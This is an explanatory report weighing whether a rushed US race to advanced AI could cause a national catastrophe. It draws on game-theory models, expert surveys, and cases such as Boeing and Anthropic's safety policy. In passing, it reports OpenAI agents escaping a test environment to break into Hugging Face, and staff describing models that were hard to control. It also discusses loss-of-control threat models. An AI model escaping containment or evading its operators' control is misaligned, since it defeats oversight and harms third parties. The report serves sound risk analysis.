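# Whether a rushed race to advanced AI could produce a national catastrophe, and what evidence would settle the question

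## What does the claim say, and what would count as a national catastrophe?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. The best-known companies are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their systems are large language models, programs that learn first from enormous quantities of text (pretraining) and then from trial, error and reward (reinforcement learning). Because these models are general-purpose, even their developers don't have a complete list of what a model can do when it goes on sale.

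An agent is an AI system that takes many steps with tools, such as running code or using the internet, to reach a goal. While a chatbot asked about a security flaw in a website will describe it, an agent can find the flaw, write a program that exploits it, and run the program. In July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI had built got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

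Two races drive the building of these systems. A race here is a competition in which companies or states expect a large reward for reaching advanced AI first. The first race is between companies. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were competing hard for the lead while both prepared to sell shares to the public. The second is between the United States and China, and the Trump administration is keen to win it. The leading American companies answer to the same government, which could in principle set and enforce rules for the first race. Nobody does this for the race between the two countries, and each company can cite that race as a reason not to slow down.

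The claim is that the race to advanced AI is moving too fast to be safe and could end in disaster for a whole country by about the end of 2030. People who make this claim disagree about what kind of disaster they mean.

### Two warnings of very different size

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, gives the milder version. He gave the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), titled "This is not the AI we were promised", on 18 February 2026. He told the Guardian that AI runs a real risk of a Hindenburg moment, as Landymore reports in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*. The Hindenburg was a German airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937, and Wooldridge says the fire ended the use of airships as a technology. He sees the same ingredients in AI, which he describes as a promising product that is "not as rigorously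 tested as you would like" and is under "unbearable" commercial pressure. His examples are a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI-driven decision that brings down a major company. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) adds an AI-driven breach of airline systems and reports his prediction that something of this kind will happen.

None of this requires machines cleverer than people. Wooldridge argued that current systems fall short of rational intelligence, according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026). Unreliable software, sold too early, would be enough. His Hindenburg analogy is also more about reputation than loss of life. The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people, fewer than any of the usual thresholds for an AI catastrophe, so the event he predicts could happen without any country suffering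 a national catastrophe.

Jacob Coxon warns of a far larger catastrophe. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, most of it at OpenAI. In posts that reached more than 100 million people, he wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in every area. He added that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays, in Greek, a Wall Street Journal interview in which he said things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

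Coxon's testimony is hard to dismiss as a way to make the product sound powerful, which is what sceptics have long suspected of talk of doom. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon is correct and that Anthropic has no plan yet. But Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what comes next, saying that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

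That admission seems to conflict with his public statement that neither company is acting responsibly. The longer text of his posts in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* suggests a way to reconcile them. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe no one else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. On this reading, he considers entering the race irresponsible in itself, whether or not anybody skips a test. Coxon's account is therefore good evidence of what people inside these companies believe and why they press on, but much weaker evidence that the companies have already cut corners.

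Press coverage often blurs the difference between a national catastrophe and human extinction. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) asked the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton whether AI might exterminate mankind, and Hinton saw "a significant chance of that". Predicting a disaster like Chernobyl is different from predicting extinction, and evidence for one prediction may not support the other.

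### Four links

For a race to produce a national catastrophe, four things have to be true in sequence.

1. Rivals compete, each expecting a large reward for arriving first.
2. The competition causes haste. Haste has a narrow meaning here: developing or deploying a system before completing the safety work that the developer would have done without rivals.
3. The haste leaves a dangerous capability or a fault in place, such as skill at designing weapons or a tendency to disregard instructions.
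4. That capability or fault causes harm on a national scale.

Hardly anyone disputes the first link. The others are all disputable and need different kinds of evidence. Company records and staff testimony can help show whether developers rushed, and tests of the models can help show whether something dangerous got through. The last link, the harm itself, depends as much on power grids, hospitals and banks as on AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of expert opinion, lists "competitive dynamics" as a risk in its own right and defines it as competition that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. That definition covers the first three links but not the harm.

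Wooldridge and Coxon would both accept the list, but they fill in the third line differently. For Wooldridge, the fault is ordinary unreliability. Coxon fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He expects it to end in loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. A fatal car update would prove Wooldridge right but make Coxon's prediction little more or less likely.

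People can agree that each link in the argument is more likely than not and still disagree about the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rivals are certain to compete and that each of the three later links has a 70% chance of holding if the one before it holds. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so someone who finds every link likely can consistently think the conclusion is unlikely.

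But companies release models repeatedly, and each release is another chance for the chain to complete. If each release carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty releases is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Real releases are not independent. Developers learn from faults in earlier models, which lowers the figure, and a fault in a method that every company uses could appear in all their models at once. Still, showing that the latest model is very probably safe does not settle whether it is safe to keep releasing new ones.

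### Will it happen, will AI cause it, and would going slower have helped?

Suppose that in 2028 criminals use an AI agent to shut down a regional power grid in midwinter, and 1,500 people die. Whether AI caused this disaster depends on uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a task with an AI system than with other tools. If the criminals could have done the same thing with ordinary hacking software, AI was involved but contributed little.

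Even if the AI was decisive, the race was to blame only if a slower pace would have prevented the harm. A slower industry might have released the same capability to the same criminals in 2030, and they would have used it to attack the same unrepaired grid. Alternatively, the grid's operators might have used those two extra years to repair it, and only this case would support the claim about the race.

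Arguments about AI risk often confuse these questions, and the wording of definitions encourages it. Under one broad definition, an AI catastrophe is any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Taken literally, that would include a nuclear war that a better AI might have prevented. The forecasting site Metaculus errs in the other direction. Its question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* appears to exclude every case in which the AI works correctly and a criminal or an army uses it to do terrible harm.

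The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts whom it surveys repeatedly, alongside forecasters with strong records and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the May and June 2026 wave, in which the Institute asked separately about a global catastrophe from any source and one directly caused by AI. The panel's written reasons show that the cause of a catastrophe can be hard to isolate. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others rejected this and considered paths that don't involve AI to be substantial dangers.

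The same survey compared a world of slow AI progress, where AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, with one of rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. This comes close to asking whether going slower would help, but it compares weaker AI with stronger AI. Testing the claim about haste requires comparing the same AI built with more care and with less.

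### How bad is a catastrophe?

Legislators, forecasters and risk researchers all put numbers on the word, and the numbers differ enormously.

| Who set the bar | Deaths | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident, by one of a few listed routes |
| New York, RAISE Act (text of June 2025) | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | Listed routes only |
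| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | At least 50 | $100 billion | AI drives the event |
| MIT, catastrophic outcome | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms |
| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | More than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period | None | None |

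In every row that gives both figures, meeting either one is enough. The two state laws set low thresholds because they are meant to impose duties on developers before any harm occurs. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers harm from a frontier model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Wooldridge's lethal car update would probably fall outside the law, however many people it killed. New York's figure of 100 comes from the bill that legislators passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, so the figure may not be in the final text.

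The LEAP bar is 50 deaths or $100 billion, and these two thresholds describe events of very different scale. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington and killed 67 people. The accident meets the death threshold, but few people would call it a national catastrophe. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about sixty times the death threshold, but the New York City comptroller's estimate of the cost to the city, $83 billion to $95 billion, falls just short of the $100 billion threshold. Hurricane Katrina passed both in 2005. It caused about $125 billion in damage and killed some 1,400 people by the National Hurricane Center's revised count, or more than 1,800 by the older one.

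American regulators value each death prevented at around $13 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule. By that rough measure, fifty deaths come to $650 million, which is close to California's $1 billion threshold but about 150 times smaller than the LEAP question's $100 billion. The LEAP question's death threshold is therefore far easier to reach than its damage threshold. In the MIT-led study, the damage threshold is easier to reach, because a million deaths come to $13 trillion. Katrina would count as catastrophic there on its damage alone, with less than one five-hundredth of the required deaths.

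*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk. When a headline reports that they gave a risk a 10% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", the experts may have had in mind a million deaths, or financial damage on the scale of one very expensive hurricane.

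The answer also depends on where the threshold is set. Around the start of 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. They gave a 75% chance on a second question with the same wording and deadline but a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion. These figures come from old copies of the questions and are now useful only as history.

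In this report, a national catastrophe means harm to one country that includes at least 1,000 deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a lasting loss of essential services or constitutional government. This is a working definition written for this report, not taken from a statute or survey. It includes September 11 and Katrina but excludes the Washington collision, which roughly matches ordinary usage. The threshold is far below extinction, so the race Coxon describes could still lead to a national catastrophe even if he is wrong about the end of humanity.

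To count as a national catastrophe, the harm must come from a single event or a connected chain of events. Otherwise, everyday losses would eventually add up to one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five such years would total more than $100 billion without any catastrophe having occurred.

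The dollar figure is about a third of one per cent of America's annual output but well over Iceland's. For a small country, the loss of essential services is the more sensible test.

Slow damage is harder to capture in a definition. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explores a path in which disinformation, concentrated wealth and power, and other harms make one another worse until together they amount to a catastrophe. There may be no single day on which anyone could count the deaths or add up the economic losses. The definition therefore includes the loss of constitutional government, though people living through such a decline would probably disagree about whether that loss had happened yet.

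## Why would a race lead developers to accept more danger?

Researchers use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to explain how a race could push sensible developers into haste. Their main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Developers who cut safety work because their rivals are cutting it may all be responding sensibly and still regret the result.

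A model like this helps identify when companies would have a reason to cut safety work, but it is not evidence that they have done so.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a model of an AI race that later researchers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

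A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose n teams have all settled on safety level s, and one of them considers cutting it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning would rise by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival, so it would gain εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it would now carry an extra risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at total safety if that figure is above 1.

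More rivals and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A higher µ increases safety because skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins when teams differ widely in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows just its own capability and when all teams know each other's. The table uses their formulas with µ = 2, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
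|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this kind of race, more information increases the danger. When developers know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. A leader far ahead can take full precautions, while one level with its nearest rival takes none.

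The pattern has exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With µ = 10 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 0.75% to 0.04%. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low.

### Does a bigger disaster make racers more careful?

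Many people expect that the prospect of a bad enough disaster would make everyone careful. An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Two firms compete for a prize of 10. They split it equally if both are careful or both rush, but a firm that rushes alone takes all of it. If a disaster happens, both firms lose L, whoever caused it. The probability of a disaster is 2% if both firms are careful and 10% if at least one rushes. Each firm's expected payoffs are as follows.

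| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 5 − 0.02L | 0 − 0.10L |
| Firm rushes | 10 − 0.10L | 5 − 0.10L |

If the rival rushes, the chance of disaster is 10% whatever the firm does. The expected loss is then the same either way, so rushing is better by 5 however large L is. If the rival is careful, rushing gains the firm an extra 5 but adds 0.08L to the expected loss, so care is better once L exceeds 62.5.

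Below 62.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by rushing no matter what its rival does, though both would be better off if both were careful. A promise to take care is then worthless unless someone can punish a firm for breaking it. Above 62.5, it is a problem of mutual assurance, in which each firm wants to be careful as long as the other is too, so the firms only need enough trust in each other.

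A firm should be careful if it puts the chance that its rival will be careful above 62.5/L. That threshold is 62.5% when L is 100 but only about 6% when L is 1,000. So a bigger disaster does encourage caution, provided each firm sees some chance that the other will be careful.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and earns that player V, and otherwise both players suffer a loss D. The second player gets nothing if the system is safe. Both players face the same expected loss from an unsafe system, so D doesn't affect whether deploying first is better than coming second. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds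 I/π. But the first player expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

Suppose deployment costs 9, the system is 90% likely to be safe, and each player would lose 90 in a disaster. Each player will deploy once V reaches 10, although deployment isn't worthwhile until V reaches 20. If the disaster is ten times worse, deployment isn't worthwhile until V reaches 110, but the players still deploy at 10.

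Good intentions can make this worse. In the first version of the example, a player that believes its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80% would deploy even a system with no commercial value, just to stop the rival from going first. Jacob Coxon described this attitude among Anthropic's staff.

Tan's algebra is right for the situation it describes, which is the right-hand column of the two-firm table. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice". Writing for the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, in 2025, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that a severe enough disaster turns the race into a coordination problem. Tan says their result differs because they model the choice before a race begins, while the cancellation applies once it is under way. But developers can be in a race without being certain that their rivals will deploy.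 If there is some chance that a rival will wait, the size of the disaster matters again.

The cancellation also occurs only if a second firm's rushing adds no danger. If the chance of disaster in the two-firm example is instead 18% when both firms rush, rushing adds eight percentage points whatever the rival does, and care is always the better choice when the loss from a disaster is above 62.5. Which version is more realistic depends on the disaster. One careless developer is enough for the first superintelligence to escape control, but if the danger is criminals misusing poorly protected models, two careless developers are probably worse than one.

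Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that both players suffer equally. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the loser a third of the prize would delay deployment until V reached 30, the point at which someone who counted both players' losses would deploy. Tan is pessimistic about "warning shots", smaller disasters that might scare people into cooperating. In the model, they have no effect unless governments respond by changing what the winner gains or what an unsafe developer loses.

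The loss that matters here is the developer's own. An AI-assisted cyberattack that costs a country $100 billion might leave the developer with a lawsuit, fewer customers and a damaged reputation. Even bankruptcy would cost its shareholders no more than the company was worth. A company may therefore have less reason to fear a national catastrophe than human extinction, since its owners and staff could expect to survive the catastrophe. Most of the damage would fall on other people, which is enough to explain haste here without Tan's cancellation.

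### When can rivals slow down together?

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers committed neither man to anything, but taken at face value they describe a problem of mutual assurance, in which each developer would pause if it could be sure the others would.

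In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep advancing a technology until each stops for good. Every advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, they never go past the point at which a firm would stop even if it thought its rival had already stopped for good. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

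This can fail if news travels slowly, because there are then equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If news is imperfect and each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium has this outcome.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to one another, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take less care. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. Even then, faster news is not always better, because at middling levels of trust it can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

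*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which firms can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the most advanced system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the danger stays the same or rises as the gap grows. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does. What the firms do depends on g, the disaster rate, how fast a firm's profits grow with its own capability (α), and how fast they shrink with its rival's (β).

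- When the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In one example, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1 and the disaster rate is 0.9. Both firms would earn more if both paced. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it also keeps racing. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep it racing. Two industries with the same technology, profits and dangers could therefore behave in opposite ways if their leaders had different expectations of each other.

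Above the upper boundary, a leader gains by slowing down temporarily, even if its rival never does, because the safe interval is worth more than the advantage it gives up. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that danger cannot deter racers. But even when danger is high, the leader keeps racing if safety research has fallen so far behind that waiting for it isn't worthwhile.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the rival can respond soon enough.

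*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of the industry's speed comes from racing, which the models above do not. It models three companies during a "takeoff", which runs from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to complete the takeoff. If a common rule set their research effort to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

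Gan attributes the difference to two forces: a contest, in which arriving earlier improves a company's chance of the commercial prize, and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 69% if it is 25%. These shares depend on which force Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the high-risk case and 44% in the low-risk case.

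These numbers are much less reliable than they look. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them choose that. Gan therefore attributes to the contest all the speed that nothing else in the model explains, although a company that thought the danger was small would also move fast. The method fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, so people who think the risk is 5% can learn little from it about why companies hurry.

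Gan's more useful result is that when one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would if every company had to follow the same rule.

### What people did in a laboratory race

Companies may not behave like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when the stakes are small. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one competitor. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had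 gone furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2.

A winner could also suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn about 61 on average in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

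Participants still chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people facing a 90% risk would be more careful than people facing 60%, but they were not. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble also did not predict how they played.

The 10% group did differ from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But the researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Some of the difference could therefore come from the makeup of the groups.

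The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so next roughly doubled. Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude, and say in their title, that falling behind mattered more than the level of risk, but the evidence for this is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step behind was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of an Unsafe choice in one version of the analysis, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In another version the effect was smaller and not significant. The effect disappeared when the player had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and the results are associations, so they do not prove that one move caused the next.

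The experiment is decent evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, as one would expect in an assurance problem, but poor evidence about how executives would weigh a national disaster. The players risked a few pounds, and only the player who took the risks could suffer the setback. In a real AI disaster, much of the harm would fall on bystanders, which ought to make people even less careful.

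### Is there really a race, and is it worth winning?

The race to advanced AI may have no finish line. Companies release a new model every few months, and the firm in second place still has customers. If there is no finish line, the winner-takes-all assumption is wrong and firms are under less pressure to rush. Suppose that in the two-firm example a lone rusher takes 7 of the 10 and its careful rival gets 3. A firm with a careful rival then does better by being careful too once L exceeds 25, compared with 62.5 under winner-takes-all.

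This objection seriously weakens Tan's argument but affects Fudenberg and Koh's much less. In their paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms have no finish line and still race when being ahead is profitable enough. A race without an end does leave more room for restraint, since each firm can watch the other and respond. But a company that expects recursive self-improvement to give the leader a permanent advantage will act as though there is a finish line, even if that expectation turns out to be wrong.

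A second reason for doubt is that a company that sells an unreliable AI system to banks and hospitals may soon lose them to a more careful rival. Where buyers can judge the quality of safety work, competition should lead to more good safety work. Gan's model leaves this out because customer revenue is not part of the payoff his companies maximise, so it may overstate their incentive to rush.

But customers only punish the faults they notice and care about. A model that helps a criminal attack a power station may still be reliable for everyone who pays for it. Some dangers also appear before there is a product to sell, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. And if one company's disaster ruined the whole industry's reputation, as Michael Wooldridge fears, its careful rivals would suffer too, so this is another harm that each company would bear only in part.

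It is also doubtful whether the United States and China are in the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". American politicians talk as if it were, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. If the paper is right about China, American haste could create the competition that is supposed to justify it. In an assurance problem, a country that wrongly believes its rival is rushing will rush too, and the rival then has good reason to do the same.

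Some scholars think developing advanced AI sooner could make relations between states safer. Sarah Kreps made this case in a 2025 essay, "Racing toward clarity", which Rendall and colleagues cite. The technology might spare leaders some of the misperceptions and miscalculations that start wars, and help them check that a rival is keeping to an arms agreement.

Rendall and colleagues reply that the race itself could start a war before anyone enjoys these benefits. The race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so two countries could each believe they would win a war. A country might also fear that its rival's AI could soon find its nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available, but the fear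 could make a government quick to strike even if it were unfounded.

Two of the three, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already opposed such a race in "Against racing to AGI" (2025). The later article adds that at most one side can win and that it may not be the United States. Its most serious objection is that humans could lose control of the AI altogether. The case for speed assumes that the first government to build advanced AI will be able to control it. If it can't, being first brings neither the security it raced for nor the clearer relations that Kreps hopes for.

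## Have companies and governments cut safety work to stay ahead?

Two cases from outside AI show what evidence to look for. Competition led Boeing to rush, and people died as a result. The makers of the Covid-19 vaccines competed just as hard but kept their safety trials.

### Boeing and the vaccine makers

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. Boeing responded in 2011 with the 737 MAX, an old design with larger engines. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

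After an 18-month investigation, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that pressure to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect the MAX's schedule. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a strong reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. It left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to this kind of fault in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the regulator. More careful work would have helped, because the problem could be fixed by comparing two sensors, as the MAX has done since it returned to service in late 2020.

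Indonesian investigators also found fault with the airline's maintenance and the crew's response, so haste was not the only cause even here. The 346 deaths also fall well short of a national catastrophe as defined earlier. But the record covers all four links of the argument, from the rivalry to the harm.

The vaccine makers were also in a race, with enormous sales at stake and a president who wanted a result before the November 2020 election. Pfizer and BioNTech nevertheless tested their vaccine in a trial of about 44,000 people, and Moderna tested its own in a trial of about 30,000. The companies saved time instead by overlapping stages they would normally have run one after another, and governments helped by paying for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. When a volunteer fell ill in September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its trials, and the American one did not resume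 for more than six weeks.

Fast development therefore does not have to be rushed. Russia did rush its Sputnik V vaccine, approving it in August 2020 before any large trial, but even that led to no known disaster. The US regulator asked for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose, so no company could reach the market first by skipping this step. Nine rival companies had also publicly promised not to apply for approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. No regulator has that kind of power over the whole American market for frontier AI.

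### The promise that Anthropic dropped

The evidence about AI companies is much thinner than the evidence about Boeing. It consists mainly of published policies, company announcements and what employees tell reporters.

The clearest case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without matching protections. This could have forced it to stop while its competitors carried on, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026, in Portuguese) explains. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version that dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

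The role of competition is documented here because the new rule takes rivals' positions into account. Anthropic seems to have decided that stopping alone would set it back a great deal and do little good, as models of an AI race predict. But it gave up a promise about the future. This would count as haste only if Anthropic also trained or released a model that it would otherwise have held back, and the public record does not show that it has.

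Anthropic's policy had already changed once in a similar way. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards without first setting out the fourth level in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level, though it had not published the more detailed warning signs. The role of competition is only an inference here, because companies also rewrite policies when early versions prove unworkable.

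Anthropic, by contrast, delayed a release over a safety concern in February 2025, according to a Bloomberg account that Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) relays in Spanish. Its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help someone make biological weapons. He postponed the release even though rivals were hurrying out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared. Amodei called the delay painful, so the pressure to release was real.

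### What staff and critics allege

On 24 November 2026 Axios published an investigation into unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. It drew on more than two dozen sources, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Some employees thought the models were too dangerous to release, and some wanted new training to stop. They described tests in which a system had been difficult or even impossible to control. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* adds that staff accused managers of prioritizing winning the race over safety, while other insiders were confident that people could stay in control.

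People who may well know allege that competition is the cause, but outsiders cannot question them. Their accounts include no example of a manager cancelling a test, or of a release date taking priority over an objection. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It also said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. That is a fair point but an awkward one for Anthropic, because if an unreleased model can do harm, holding back its release is only part of the answer, and the decision to train it matters just as much.

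Some insiders have given similar warnings under their own names. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Pachocki was warning about the near future, but two days later Jacob Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon also told Mills in an interview, however, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

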